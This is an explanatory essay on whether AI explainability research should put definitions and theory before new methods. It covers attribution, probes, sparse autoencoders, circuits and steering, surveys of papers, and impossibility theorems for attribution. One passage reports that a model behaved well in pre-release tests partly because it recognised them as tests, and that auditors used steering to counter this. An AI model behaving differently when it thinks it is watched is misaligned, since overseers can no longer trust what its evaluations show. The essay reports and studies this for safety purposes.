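# Should explainability research put foundations and theory before new methods?

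## What the disagreement is about

Explainability research, which many researchers call interpretability, tries to show why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Most of it concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts those weights automatically, so no engineer writes the rules the network follows, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many methods without agreeing on what an explanation is or how to tell a good one from a bad one. Some conclude that the field should settle those questions before it builds more methods. Others think the field will make faster progress by building methods and trying them on concrete tasks, and that definitions can follow.

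The order of work matters because people want explanations for decisions with real consequences. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, since doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern, and good accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem. The law also requires some decisions to be explainable, as Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in an April 2025 essay. To judge safety, inspectors would like to check a complex system's reasoning as well as its results, because nobody can list in advance every situation in which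 it may fail. However, researchers, money and computing time are limited, and a wrong explanation can do more harm than none if it makes an inspector confident.

### The main families of method

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, an attribution method might assign −0.4 to the applicant's existing debt, −0.1 to a short employment record and +0.2 to income. For images, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would change the output most if they were altered. In the simplest version, the score of pixel *i* is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ. A saliency map holds only for the image it was computed on, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

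The other families examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from those numbers. For example, researchers could record a customer-service chatbot's activations on a few thousand messages, label each message angry or calm, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the activations contain information about anger, but the chatbot may not use it.

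Probes require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, much as a musician might write down a chord as its separate notes:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction for a given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many items, so almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers then collect the texts on which an item is active and use them to name it. For the chatbot, one item might respond to late parcels and another to requests for a refund. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers were extracting such features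 from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". To do this, the network must register that John's name occurs twice and pass on the other name, and the circuit would be the components that do so. To test the claim, researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and check whether the model still outputs "Mary". They also disable the circuit and check whether the model stops doing so.

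Steering changes a chatbot's behaviour directly. To make replies more polite, researchers average the chatbot's activations over polite replies, subtract the average over curt ones, and add the difference, a direction for politeness, while the chatbot composes a new reply. Anthropic has already used steering in a safety decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a team there audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, because the model's good conduct in tests partly reflected its recognising them as tests. Steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but it does not by itself show how the network produces that behaviour in ordinary use.

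Most work on circuits and sparse autoencoders is called mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, and probes and steering are often discussed alongside it. All five families normally yield post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model is trained. The alternative is a model that people can read from the start. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts a model of three rules with COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The small model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives. Anyone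 can apply the three rules by hand and dispute them without further explanation.

### The complaint of 2016 and the proposal of 2017

Researchers have questioned what explainability methods achieve for nearly as long as the methods have existed. In a 2016 workshop paper, Lipton argued that "interpretability" had no fixed technical meaning, although authors used the word as if it did. Some authors meant transparency, which could mean that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure comes with mathematical guarantees. Others meant post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing any mechanism. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models are considered interpretable, for example, but one with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is harder to work through than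 a compact neural network. Two papers could therefore both claim an "interpretable" model and have almost nothing in common. Lipton asked authors to fix a definition and, for post-hoc methods, to name an objective and present evidence that the method meets it. He based his argument on a critical reading of the literature and did not count how many papers fell short.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the complaint into a programme for testing. They first argued that some systems need no explanation, such as one that sorts letters by postcode, because errors do little harm or because long use has validated the system. Explanations become useful when a problem cannot be fully specified. For example, an engineer cannot list every way a self-driving car might fail, and a bank cannot encode every form of unfairness. For those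 cases they proposed three levels of evaluation.

- Experts on real tasks: doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how well explanations written by other people would help them.
- Laypeople on simplified tasks: participants receive an explanation and an input, for instance, and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
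- No people at all: a formal measure, such as the sparsity of a model, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Formal measures, the least expensive level of evaluation, depend on the other levels. A count of rules gives little evidence of quality unless someone has already shown that people cope better with fewer rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought formal measures most suitable for kinds of model that human experiments had validated, though they also accepted these measures for immature methods.

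The 2017 paper sought definitions empirically rather than putting theory first. The authors imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Statistical techniques could then extract the factors that make explanations work. Filling the table requires methods to exist already. It is also expensive, as they conceded, because each cell requires a study in a real application.

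### The main positions

The argument has at least five sides. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) want the field to put foundations ahead of ad-hoc methods, which are techniques introduced without a precise statement of what they should show or what would count as failure. Task-driven pragmatists, chiefly Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by results on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for goals nobody can yet test. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, defends ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims at a full understanding of how networks work. Rudin prefers readable models to explanations of unreadable ones, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI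 safety researcher, doubts that the mechanistic programme will succeed. Other divisions are possible. Barez and colleagues, for example, distinguish six orientations within mechanistic interpretability alone.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a user generally does not know which. It can also match the model's outputs closely and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She adds that black boxes are often unnecessary, because simple and complex models usually perform about equally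 well when data come as meaningful columns. She therefore proposes a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) instead states the rule so that the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and expects that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

Rudin's favourite example, COMPAS, is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself says its documentation suggests that it would be readable if published. Large language models are opaque because of their size and structure. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, note that these models have no known form that is readable by design. They prefer readable models where they are feasible and ask for better foundations where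 they are not.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues from the complexity of AI systems. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see little reason to expect that tracing individual neurons will work better. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they argue that if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the dangers tend to lie. This is a strong argument against expecting a brief account of an entire model, but a much weaker one against using a probe to look for one property. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from the past decade of research "roughly nonexistent", which is too sweeping if gains in performance count. *Assessing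 skeptical views of interpretability research*, published on a Stanford site, cites several such gains, including a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors find a leading image classifier, though whether safety has gained as much is a separate question.

Hendrycks is less of an outsider to the field than the article's title suggests. He helped develop representation engineering, which he and Hiscott recommend. This approach studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and in practice it includes a good deal of steering. They doubt the approach of explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards.

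### Three meanings of "foundations"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "foundations", which people use for at least three kinds of work. It can mean proofs about explanation methods, such as a theorem that an attribution method's scores always add up to the model's output. It can also mean agreed definitions and tests of success, or a theory of how networks compute, including what their internal units are and why training produces them. Progress on one may not advance the others. A proof that the scores add up does not show that a loan officer who sees them makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations very accurately without showing whether the network computes with the items in the autoencoder's dictionary.

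Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly want definitions and tests. They say that foundations include more than theorems about existing methods, and that useful guarantees are possible without a complete theory of deep learning. Gao's preference is nearly the opposite. He wants the understanding of networks that a theory would provide, and is content to proceed without a watertight definition of "full understanding" as long as researchers can measure progress with increasingly strict tests. Nanda's team also insists on measurement but considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, so it disagrees with Gao about whether to pursue a theory now. Gao and Moshkovitz differ over how much must be defined first.

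The pragmatic position also involves some foundational work. Nanda and colleagues call proxy tasks essential, and they ask of each one whether success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the final goal. Choosing such a task means stating in advance what would count as success or failure, which is a foundation in the sense of definitions and tests. They reached this view partly because they regretted their own work on sparse autoencoders, where for much of 2024 they had improved technical scores without knowing what level of error would be good enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues make much the same complaint about metrics across the field. They also describe their ordering of the problems as a logical dependency, and accept that a researcher may start from an application and discover from it which definition is missing.

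The two groups disagree about whose tests should count and how widely they should apply. Moshkovitz and colleagues want each test to specify the people an explanation is for, and want automated measures checked against how those people perform. The DeepMind team chooses a task for each project based on how relevant the task is to advanced AI, and many of its tasks involve no user of explanations.

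### A dispute about shares of effort

None of these authors asks the others to stop work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a pause in developing methods, and they exempt from their criticism research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding. Nanda and colleagues want more researchers to become pragmatic "on the margin", but do not call ambitious work useless. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce the resources for mechanistic interpretability in line with its record, but would not end all exploration of it. Rudin comes nearest to a prohibition, but her mandate would restrict what organisations deploy in courts and hospitals, not what laboratories study.

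The disagreement is about where the next grant or the next year of a team's time should go, and the answer may differ between a hospital's risk score and a large language model. Because of this, an example of a method that worked or failed is limited evidence unless there is some indication of what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

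## What surveys of papers and practitioners show

To support their priorities, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed recent conference papers and a small group of people who use explanation methods. They concluded that the field works in the wrong order, with researchers building a method first and deciding later, if at all, what it should achieve. When two methods have no stated goal, nobody can say which is better, and the next researcher has little reason to build on either. A field can add methods this way for years without learning which of them work.

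*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) grew out of a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explainability at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Srinivas and his fellow organisers asked for papers on applications but received surprisingly few. They planned to write a retrospective on the workshop, then came to think that the whole field had the same problem. Because they held this view before they counted anything, the way they counted deserves a close look.

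### Four challenges and a checklist

The paper lists four challenges: definitions, properties, evaluation and applications. Even popular types of explanation lack an agreed definition, such as the "concepts" that sparse autoencoders are supposed to find. Many methods also have settings with no clear meaning. For example, LIME, a feature attribution method, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. The user has to decide how similar those inputs should be, and no definition determines which choice gives the right attribution scores.

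Moshkovitz and colleagues think counterfactual explanations do better. Such an explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank's model would have approved her if her income had been $5,000 higher. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, write the goal as an optimisation problem, where f is the model, x is the applicant's data and d measures distance:

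find the c that minimises d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Anyone can check whether a proposed counterfactual c changes the decision, and can refute the explanation by finding a closer counterfactual that also changes it. The definition doesn't specify the distance d, so someone has to choose it. Bhatt and colleagues report that it is unclear what exactly a counterfactual should optimise.

Properties are the qualities that an explanation needs for its purpose. Faithfulness is usually one of them but is rarely enough. A counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to the model but depend on a change the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. A saliency map can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found on a mammogram, but give no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

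The complaint about evaluation is that researchers rarely connect proofs about a method, automated scores and human trials to one another. For instance, a stability score is useful only if stable explanations help someone, and Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat that benefit as a hypothesis to test separately for each task.

The challenge of applications is working out what a person can do with an explanation. A developer who finds a fault can change the training data, but a doctor who finds it may have no authority to retrain the model. Most methods show information about a model without specifying who should act on it or what they can change.

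From these challenges the authors derive a checklist for new papers:

- a precise definition of the goal, tied to a use and a user
- claims that some experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the stated goal
- a concrete application, rather than a vague promise to increase trust
- an evaluation with people in the intended setting or, failing that, with an automated measure that researchers have validated for the task.

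Srinivas and his coauthors do not expect every paper to meet all five criteria, and he admits that their own papers don't always do so. He is strict only about the second, and advises researchers to consider removing claims that nobody could easily refute. He and his coauthors also want reviewers to accept a well-formulated problem or a good evaluation as a contribution on its own. These requests are modest and consistent with their statement that they don't want methods research to pause. However, the paper gives no evidence that work which meets the checklist has been more useful than work which does not.

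### What 617 papers claim

For the literature survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the papers that were mainly about explainability. This left 617 papers, and they used the model to answer 20 yes/no questions about each.

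| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| A concrete downstream effect, shown in experiments | 76% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The researchers checked the model's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, each about one paper. They agreed with the model on 22, or 88%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 96%. There was also only about one check per question, so nobody knows whether the model is worse at some questions than others.

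As a rough check, suppose that for each question, the model gives a wrong answer for 12% of papers. If all the errors went in one direction, the true share could differ from the reported one by 12 percentage points. The share of papers with a new method would then be between 65% and 89%, still a clear majority. The share with a formal definition would be between 0% and 23%, so errors alone could account for the reported 11%. The reported results vary little between conferences, but a model that makes the same mistake everywhere would also produce stable results.

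The main text gives the period as 2023–2024, but the appendix lists ICLR for 2024 and 2025, and NeurIPS and ICML for 2023 and 2024. The averages also weight each conference equally, regardless of how many papers it contributed. Neither point is likely to change the overall findings.

The wording of the questions matters more. The survey recorded only what papers claim, because its authors did not trust a language model to judge scientific merit. A paper that claims a faithfulness test may have run a poor one, so 56% probably overstates how common good practice is. The count of papers with definitions may instead be too low. The model checked for a formal mathematical definition of explainability or interpretability, but the authors say elsewhere that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. A paper that explained clearly in words what it was trying to show, and to whom, could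 satisfy their recommendation and still be counted as having no definition.

The sample also fits the argument poorly, since the criticism concerns post-hoc methods that promise to help people. The language model classed only about 25% of papers as mainly about post-hoc explanation, and about 50% as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. A paper that proposes a new interpretable model adds to the 77%, even though the authors favour such models. Another 19% of papers are mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and some of these presumably belong to the research on model internals that the authors exempt. The authors do not report the share of new methods among post-hoc papers alone, which they would need to support the thesis directly.

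In the survey, 76% of papers claim a concrete downstream effect, which also fits poorly with the thesis. Srinivas summarises the survey by saying that "very few think about applications, evaluations or definitions", which matches the figure for definitions but not those for applications or faithfulness tests. The summary can be partly reconciled with the applications figure, because the question covered any experiment that, for example, improved a model's performance or exposed a spurious correlation. A researcher can do that on a standard dataset without changing how anyone works, and the low share of user studies suggests that this is often what happened. If so, the complaint should be the narrower one that papers demonstrate effects only in the laboratory, not that they ignore applications.

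### Whether so many method papers are a fault

The 77% share may not be unusual for machine learning. The paper gives no comparable figure for the field as a whole, but machine learning conferences have always favoured new methods, and a survey of papers on image recognition or translation might well find a similar share.

The closest comparison is *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed explainability papers from an earlier period, 2014 to 2020, at twelve computer-science conferences. Of the 361 papers included, 312 (86%) introduced a method. The review included only papers that introduce, apply or evaluate an explanation method, which excludes some theoretical work and raises the share of method papers. The comparison therefore cannot show that this share has fallen since then, but it gives no sign that it has risen.

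A high share of method papers would not be a fault in itself, even by the authors' own reasoning. They accept that deep learning advanced through methods that preceded theory, but reply that those methods had benchmarks on which everyone could see progress. Srinivas likewise hopes that explainability will find its own ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that computer vision adopted as its common test. If better benchmarks are the remedy, a field could be healthy with 77% method papers, provided that it tested the methods against a common and meaningful standard. In the survey, 74% of papers claim to compare their work with existing methods, but the survey did not examine whether the tests were good enough to make those comparisons useful.

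### Thirty-four people who use explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people with direct experience of explanation methods about a recent project. They received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only readable models. Of the remaining 34 respondents, about 71% worked in academia and 18%, or six people, in industry. The results therefore mostly describe researchers and provide little evidence about hospitals or banks.

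When asked why they chose a method, 52.9% mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% mentioned popularity. Only 29.4% said rigorous research backed it. Feature attribution was by far the most common type of method, but the 24 people who had used it named 16 techniques. Only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey can hardly support any conclusion about that area.

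Respondents most often said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation (44.1%) or had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users (also 44.1%). Fitting the method into their existing work was a problem for 38.2%. To judge correctness, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge and 35.3% used a quantitative measure, while 23.5% did not evaluate it. Despite this, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly with their goals and 32.4% said it had helped moderately. Only one person said it had not helped.

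These percentages are imprecise. A figure of 44.1% represents 15 people, and even with a random sample, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 29% to 61%. The respondents chose whether to answer, so they were not a random sample, and the authors acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more eager to take part.

Most respondents got something useful from methods without agreed foundations, which a pragmatist could take as good news. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that the benefits were informal and hard to reproduce, and that practitioners in earlier research were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Since 26 of the 34 found the method at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check its quality, at least seven must belong to both groups. Those seven may have had other evidence of success, such as a bug they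 found and fixed, or they may just have found the explanations convincing. The survey did not measure how their projects turned out.

The paper concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of fundamentals, not a lack of methods. The difficulty of checking quality supports the first claim. The second is less secure because the listed difficulties did not include methods that were too inaccurate or could not answer the respondent's question. Few respondents (11.8%) lacked an easy ready-made implementation, but someone with plenty of software to choose from can still need a better method.

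### Other counts of how researchers evaluate explanations

The review by Nauta and colleagues gives better evidence on evaluation because people read the papers. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 33% relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one method paper in twenty included a study with such experts.

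An explanation that looks reasonable may still be wrong about the model. If an image classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a faithful saliency map will highlight the watermark and look absurd, while a map that highlights the horse will look sensible but mislead. Nauta and colleagues found that quantitative evaluations often overlook this problem. They distinguished twelve properties of a good explanation, and the papers that measured only one often chose "coherence", which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe.

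The review also contains evidence against putting theory first. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. Researchers evaluated their methods better even as methods multiplied, without first agreeing on a definition. But the share with user studies, which Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the most important tests, stayed at around 20%.

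Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainability in the Scopus database, then used a second keyword search to narrow these to 253 that mentioned human evaluation. After reading those, they concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their methods on people. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the second search covered only titles and abstracts and required a word such as "user" or "human" close to one such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". "Study" was not a search term, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study".

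*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), another review, suggests that the search missed many papers. It covers 121 user studies in a single area of research, nearly as many as the number of papers Suh and colleagues found in the entire field. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. This is a fair defence of their general point, but it doesn't justify the figure in their title.

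| Survey | Papers | Who or what judged them | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 method papers, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Human reviewers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, three conferences, 2023–2025 | Language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | Keyword search, then human reviewers | 0.7% |

The fall from 22% to 11% does not show that practice has deteriorated, because the surveys cover different conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to papers from the computer-vision conference CVPR and the language-processing conference ACL, 19–20% had a user study. They note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not include. The best-supported part of the complaint is that most papers on explainability involve no test with people,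 as all three surveys found.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they examined did not report the number of participants, and that some evaluations involved only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. Researchers would learn little about whether explanations help just by running more studies of this kind.

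### Use inside organisations and influence on research

Interviews can show what happens after publication, which counts of papers cannot. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations, including some twenty data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. In organisations that did use them, the explanations usually went to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to debug it. People affected by the model's decisions rarely saw an explanation.

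The interviews include cases that support both sides. One company had trained a network to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heatmaps showed that its output depended on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. A simple attribution method with no agreed definition behind it had revealed a real fault. But the same company could not combine heatmaps across 100 million video frames, so its engineers had to inspect videos one at a time.

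An insurance company had less success when it tried to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policies. It used a technique that estimates the influence of each training example on a prediction. The calculation was too slow to serve customers, and it often returned the same unusual drivers for everyone because outliers influenced all the predictions. The company had wanted similar drivers, but the method found influential ones. A clear definition might have revealed this mismatch between goal and method in advance.

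Bhatt and colleagues conclude that organisations lack frameworks for deciding why they want an explanation, and they recommend identifying the audience and purpose before choosing a technique. This supports the call for definitions. They also found other obstacles, including slow computation, privacy risks and the difficulty of finding realistic counterfactuals. Better methods could help with all three. The interviews predate the wide use of large language models, so they are a poor guide to current practice with them.

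The strongest evidence against the claim that results do not accumulate comes from research on language processing. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. They found that most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from researchers working on other topics. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these 138 people, all but five considered interpretability work important, and most thought progress over the previous five years would have been possible without it but slower. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas.

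The survey has the usual problem of self-selection, since its authors advertised it partly through their own networks. Respondents who knew interpretability research best were also more critical of its effect on progress. When asked what was missing, respondents mentioned unification, actionable recommendations, and standardised, robust methods, which is close to the list in the ICML paper. Many new methods in other areas drew on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers cited such findings without depending on them.

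Mosbach and colleagues also define their subject broadly, as any work that aims to understand language models and systems more deeply. Much of this work resembles the research that Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt. Both papers could therefore be right, since studies that try to understand models may well influence later research while methods meant to help a doctor or a loan officer accumulate without anyone learning which ones help.

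### Agreement on the diagnosis, but not on the remedy

Detailed published replies to the ICML paper are still hard to find, but several other papers make similar complaints. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, say that the purpose of explanation algorithms often remains unclear. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, describes a field so fragmented that researchers rely on surveys of surveys. A 2026 position paper on genomics, *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, objects to the field's lack of agreed standards for evaluating and reporting results.

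The complaint is widespread, but the papers propose different foundations. Bordt and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistic, a number that summarises a complicated function, and to work out which human questions it can answer. Karimi looks for a foundation in causality. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, instead asks anyone who proposes a method to name a task that it improves and to provide a model of how people would use the explanation. A funder who agreed with the complaint would still have to choose among these programmes, and none of the surveys compares what the programmes have achieved.

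## Theorems about what attribution methods cannot show

Explainability research already has foundations in the sense of proofs about its methods. Researchers derived the two best-known attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, from axioms, properties that any sensible score should supposedly have. Later theorems show that people cannot always use scores with those properties to answer ordinary questions, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. This history does not clearly support either side of the debate, because the methods began with theory but still lacked a stated task.

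### The axioms and the formulas

Both methods explain the difference between a model's output for an input x and its output for a baseline b. The baseline may be a single reference input, such as a black image, or an average over the training data. Two axioms matter most here. If f is the model, p the number of features and φⱼ the score of feature j, then completeness requires the scores to add up to the whole difference:

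φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − f(b)

The earlier loan scores of −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 add up to −0.3, so they satisfy completeness if, for example, the model outputs 0.6 for the average applicant and 0.3 for this one. Linearity applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to depend only on that feature's function.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

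φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features "join" the input one at a time, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their values from x and the others have baseline values. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually approximates the sum.

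Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that both methods are complete and linear. For Integrated Gradients, this holds only if the model is smooth enough along the path. The method's inventors had made a broader claim, which other researchers later showed was false in general.

The axioms also leave less freedom than they seem to. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) combine completeness and a stronger form of linearity with the requirement that a feature the model ignores must score zero. They prove that, for a nearly linear model, any method meeting these conditions gives each feature a score of roughly the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline. The permitted deviation grows with the model's curvature and the number of features, so the theorem barely constrains the scores for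 a strongly curved model of large images. They consider the axioms too restrictive, so they keep only linearity and build scores up from very simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Someone still has to decide how to score these functions, and different choices reproduce several existing methods.

### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

A model with one feature is enough to show what a complete score can hide. Take the baseline 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

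- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x
- h(x) = 1 − x up to x = 0.5, then x

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

An applicant at x = 1 who wants a higher output should raise the feature under f and lower it under g, but the attribution is 1 in both cases. Under h the attribution is 0, although the output rises as steeply as it does under f. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. That inference is invalid in general, though the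 study's conclusion may have been correct.

Their main theorem extends the example to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output falls as a feature rises near the input, and sees only the attribution. She answers "it falls" with some probability that may depend on the score. Her true positive rate is the lowest probability with which she gives that answer among all the models whose output falls. Her false positive rate is the highest probability with which she gives it among all the models whose output rises. For any complete and linear method,

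true positive rate ≤ false positive rate.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives a rate of 0.5 for both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same bound holds for other questions about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output depends on a watermark.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the direction.

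The proof changes the function away from the input, as with g. A flexible class contains a model with any given combination of local behaviour and score, so we can choose a rising model and a falling model with the same score. The user must answer "it falls" with the same probability q for both, so her true positive rate is at most q and her false positive rate is at least q.

The plain gradient avoids this problem for small enough changes, because it is the slope at the input. It can still mislead about larger changes. At x = 0.4, for example, the slope of g is +3, but increasing x to 1.5 lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.5.

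### Whether the failure goes beyond the worst case

A worst-case bound doesn't show how often attribution methods fail. The theorem guarantees only that they fail for some functions in a flexible class, and such a class contains many functions that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. The paper reports that at x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. However, the proof assumes that the baseline has a mean of zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.9, which the stated result allows, the signs disagree for only about 1% of models. The calculation therefore supports the narrower claim that attributions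 can often mislead when the baseline is far from the input.

The experiment used ten small networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. It tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range led to a higher output than lowering it, and if changing the feature affected the output unusually strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

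The failure occurred in ordinary trained networks, not just in contrived functions. But part of the result for the first question may come from the experimenters treating a higher score as stronger evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. This is wrong even for f(x) = x. If the baseline is 0 and the input is −1, the attribution is −1, although raising x raises the output. For linear models, dividing the score by the input minus the baseline would fix this. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because the input minus the baseline is then never negative. Still, people do read scores without this correction, and the experimenters followed published practice. The image results are weaker evidence, because each "feature" was a single pixel and hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does.

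### Asking the model directly

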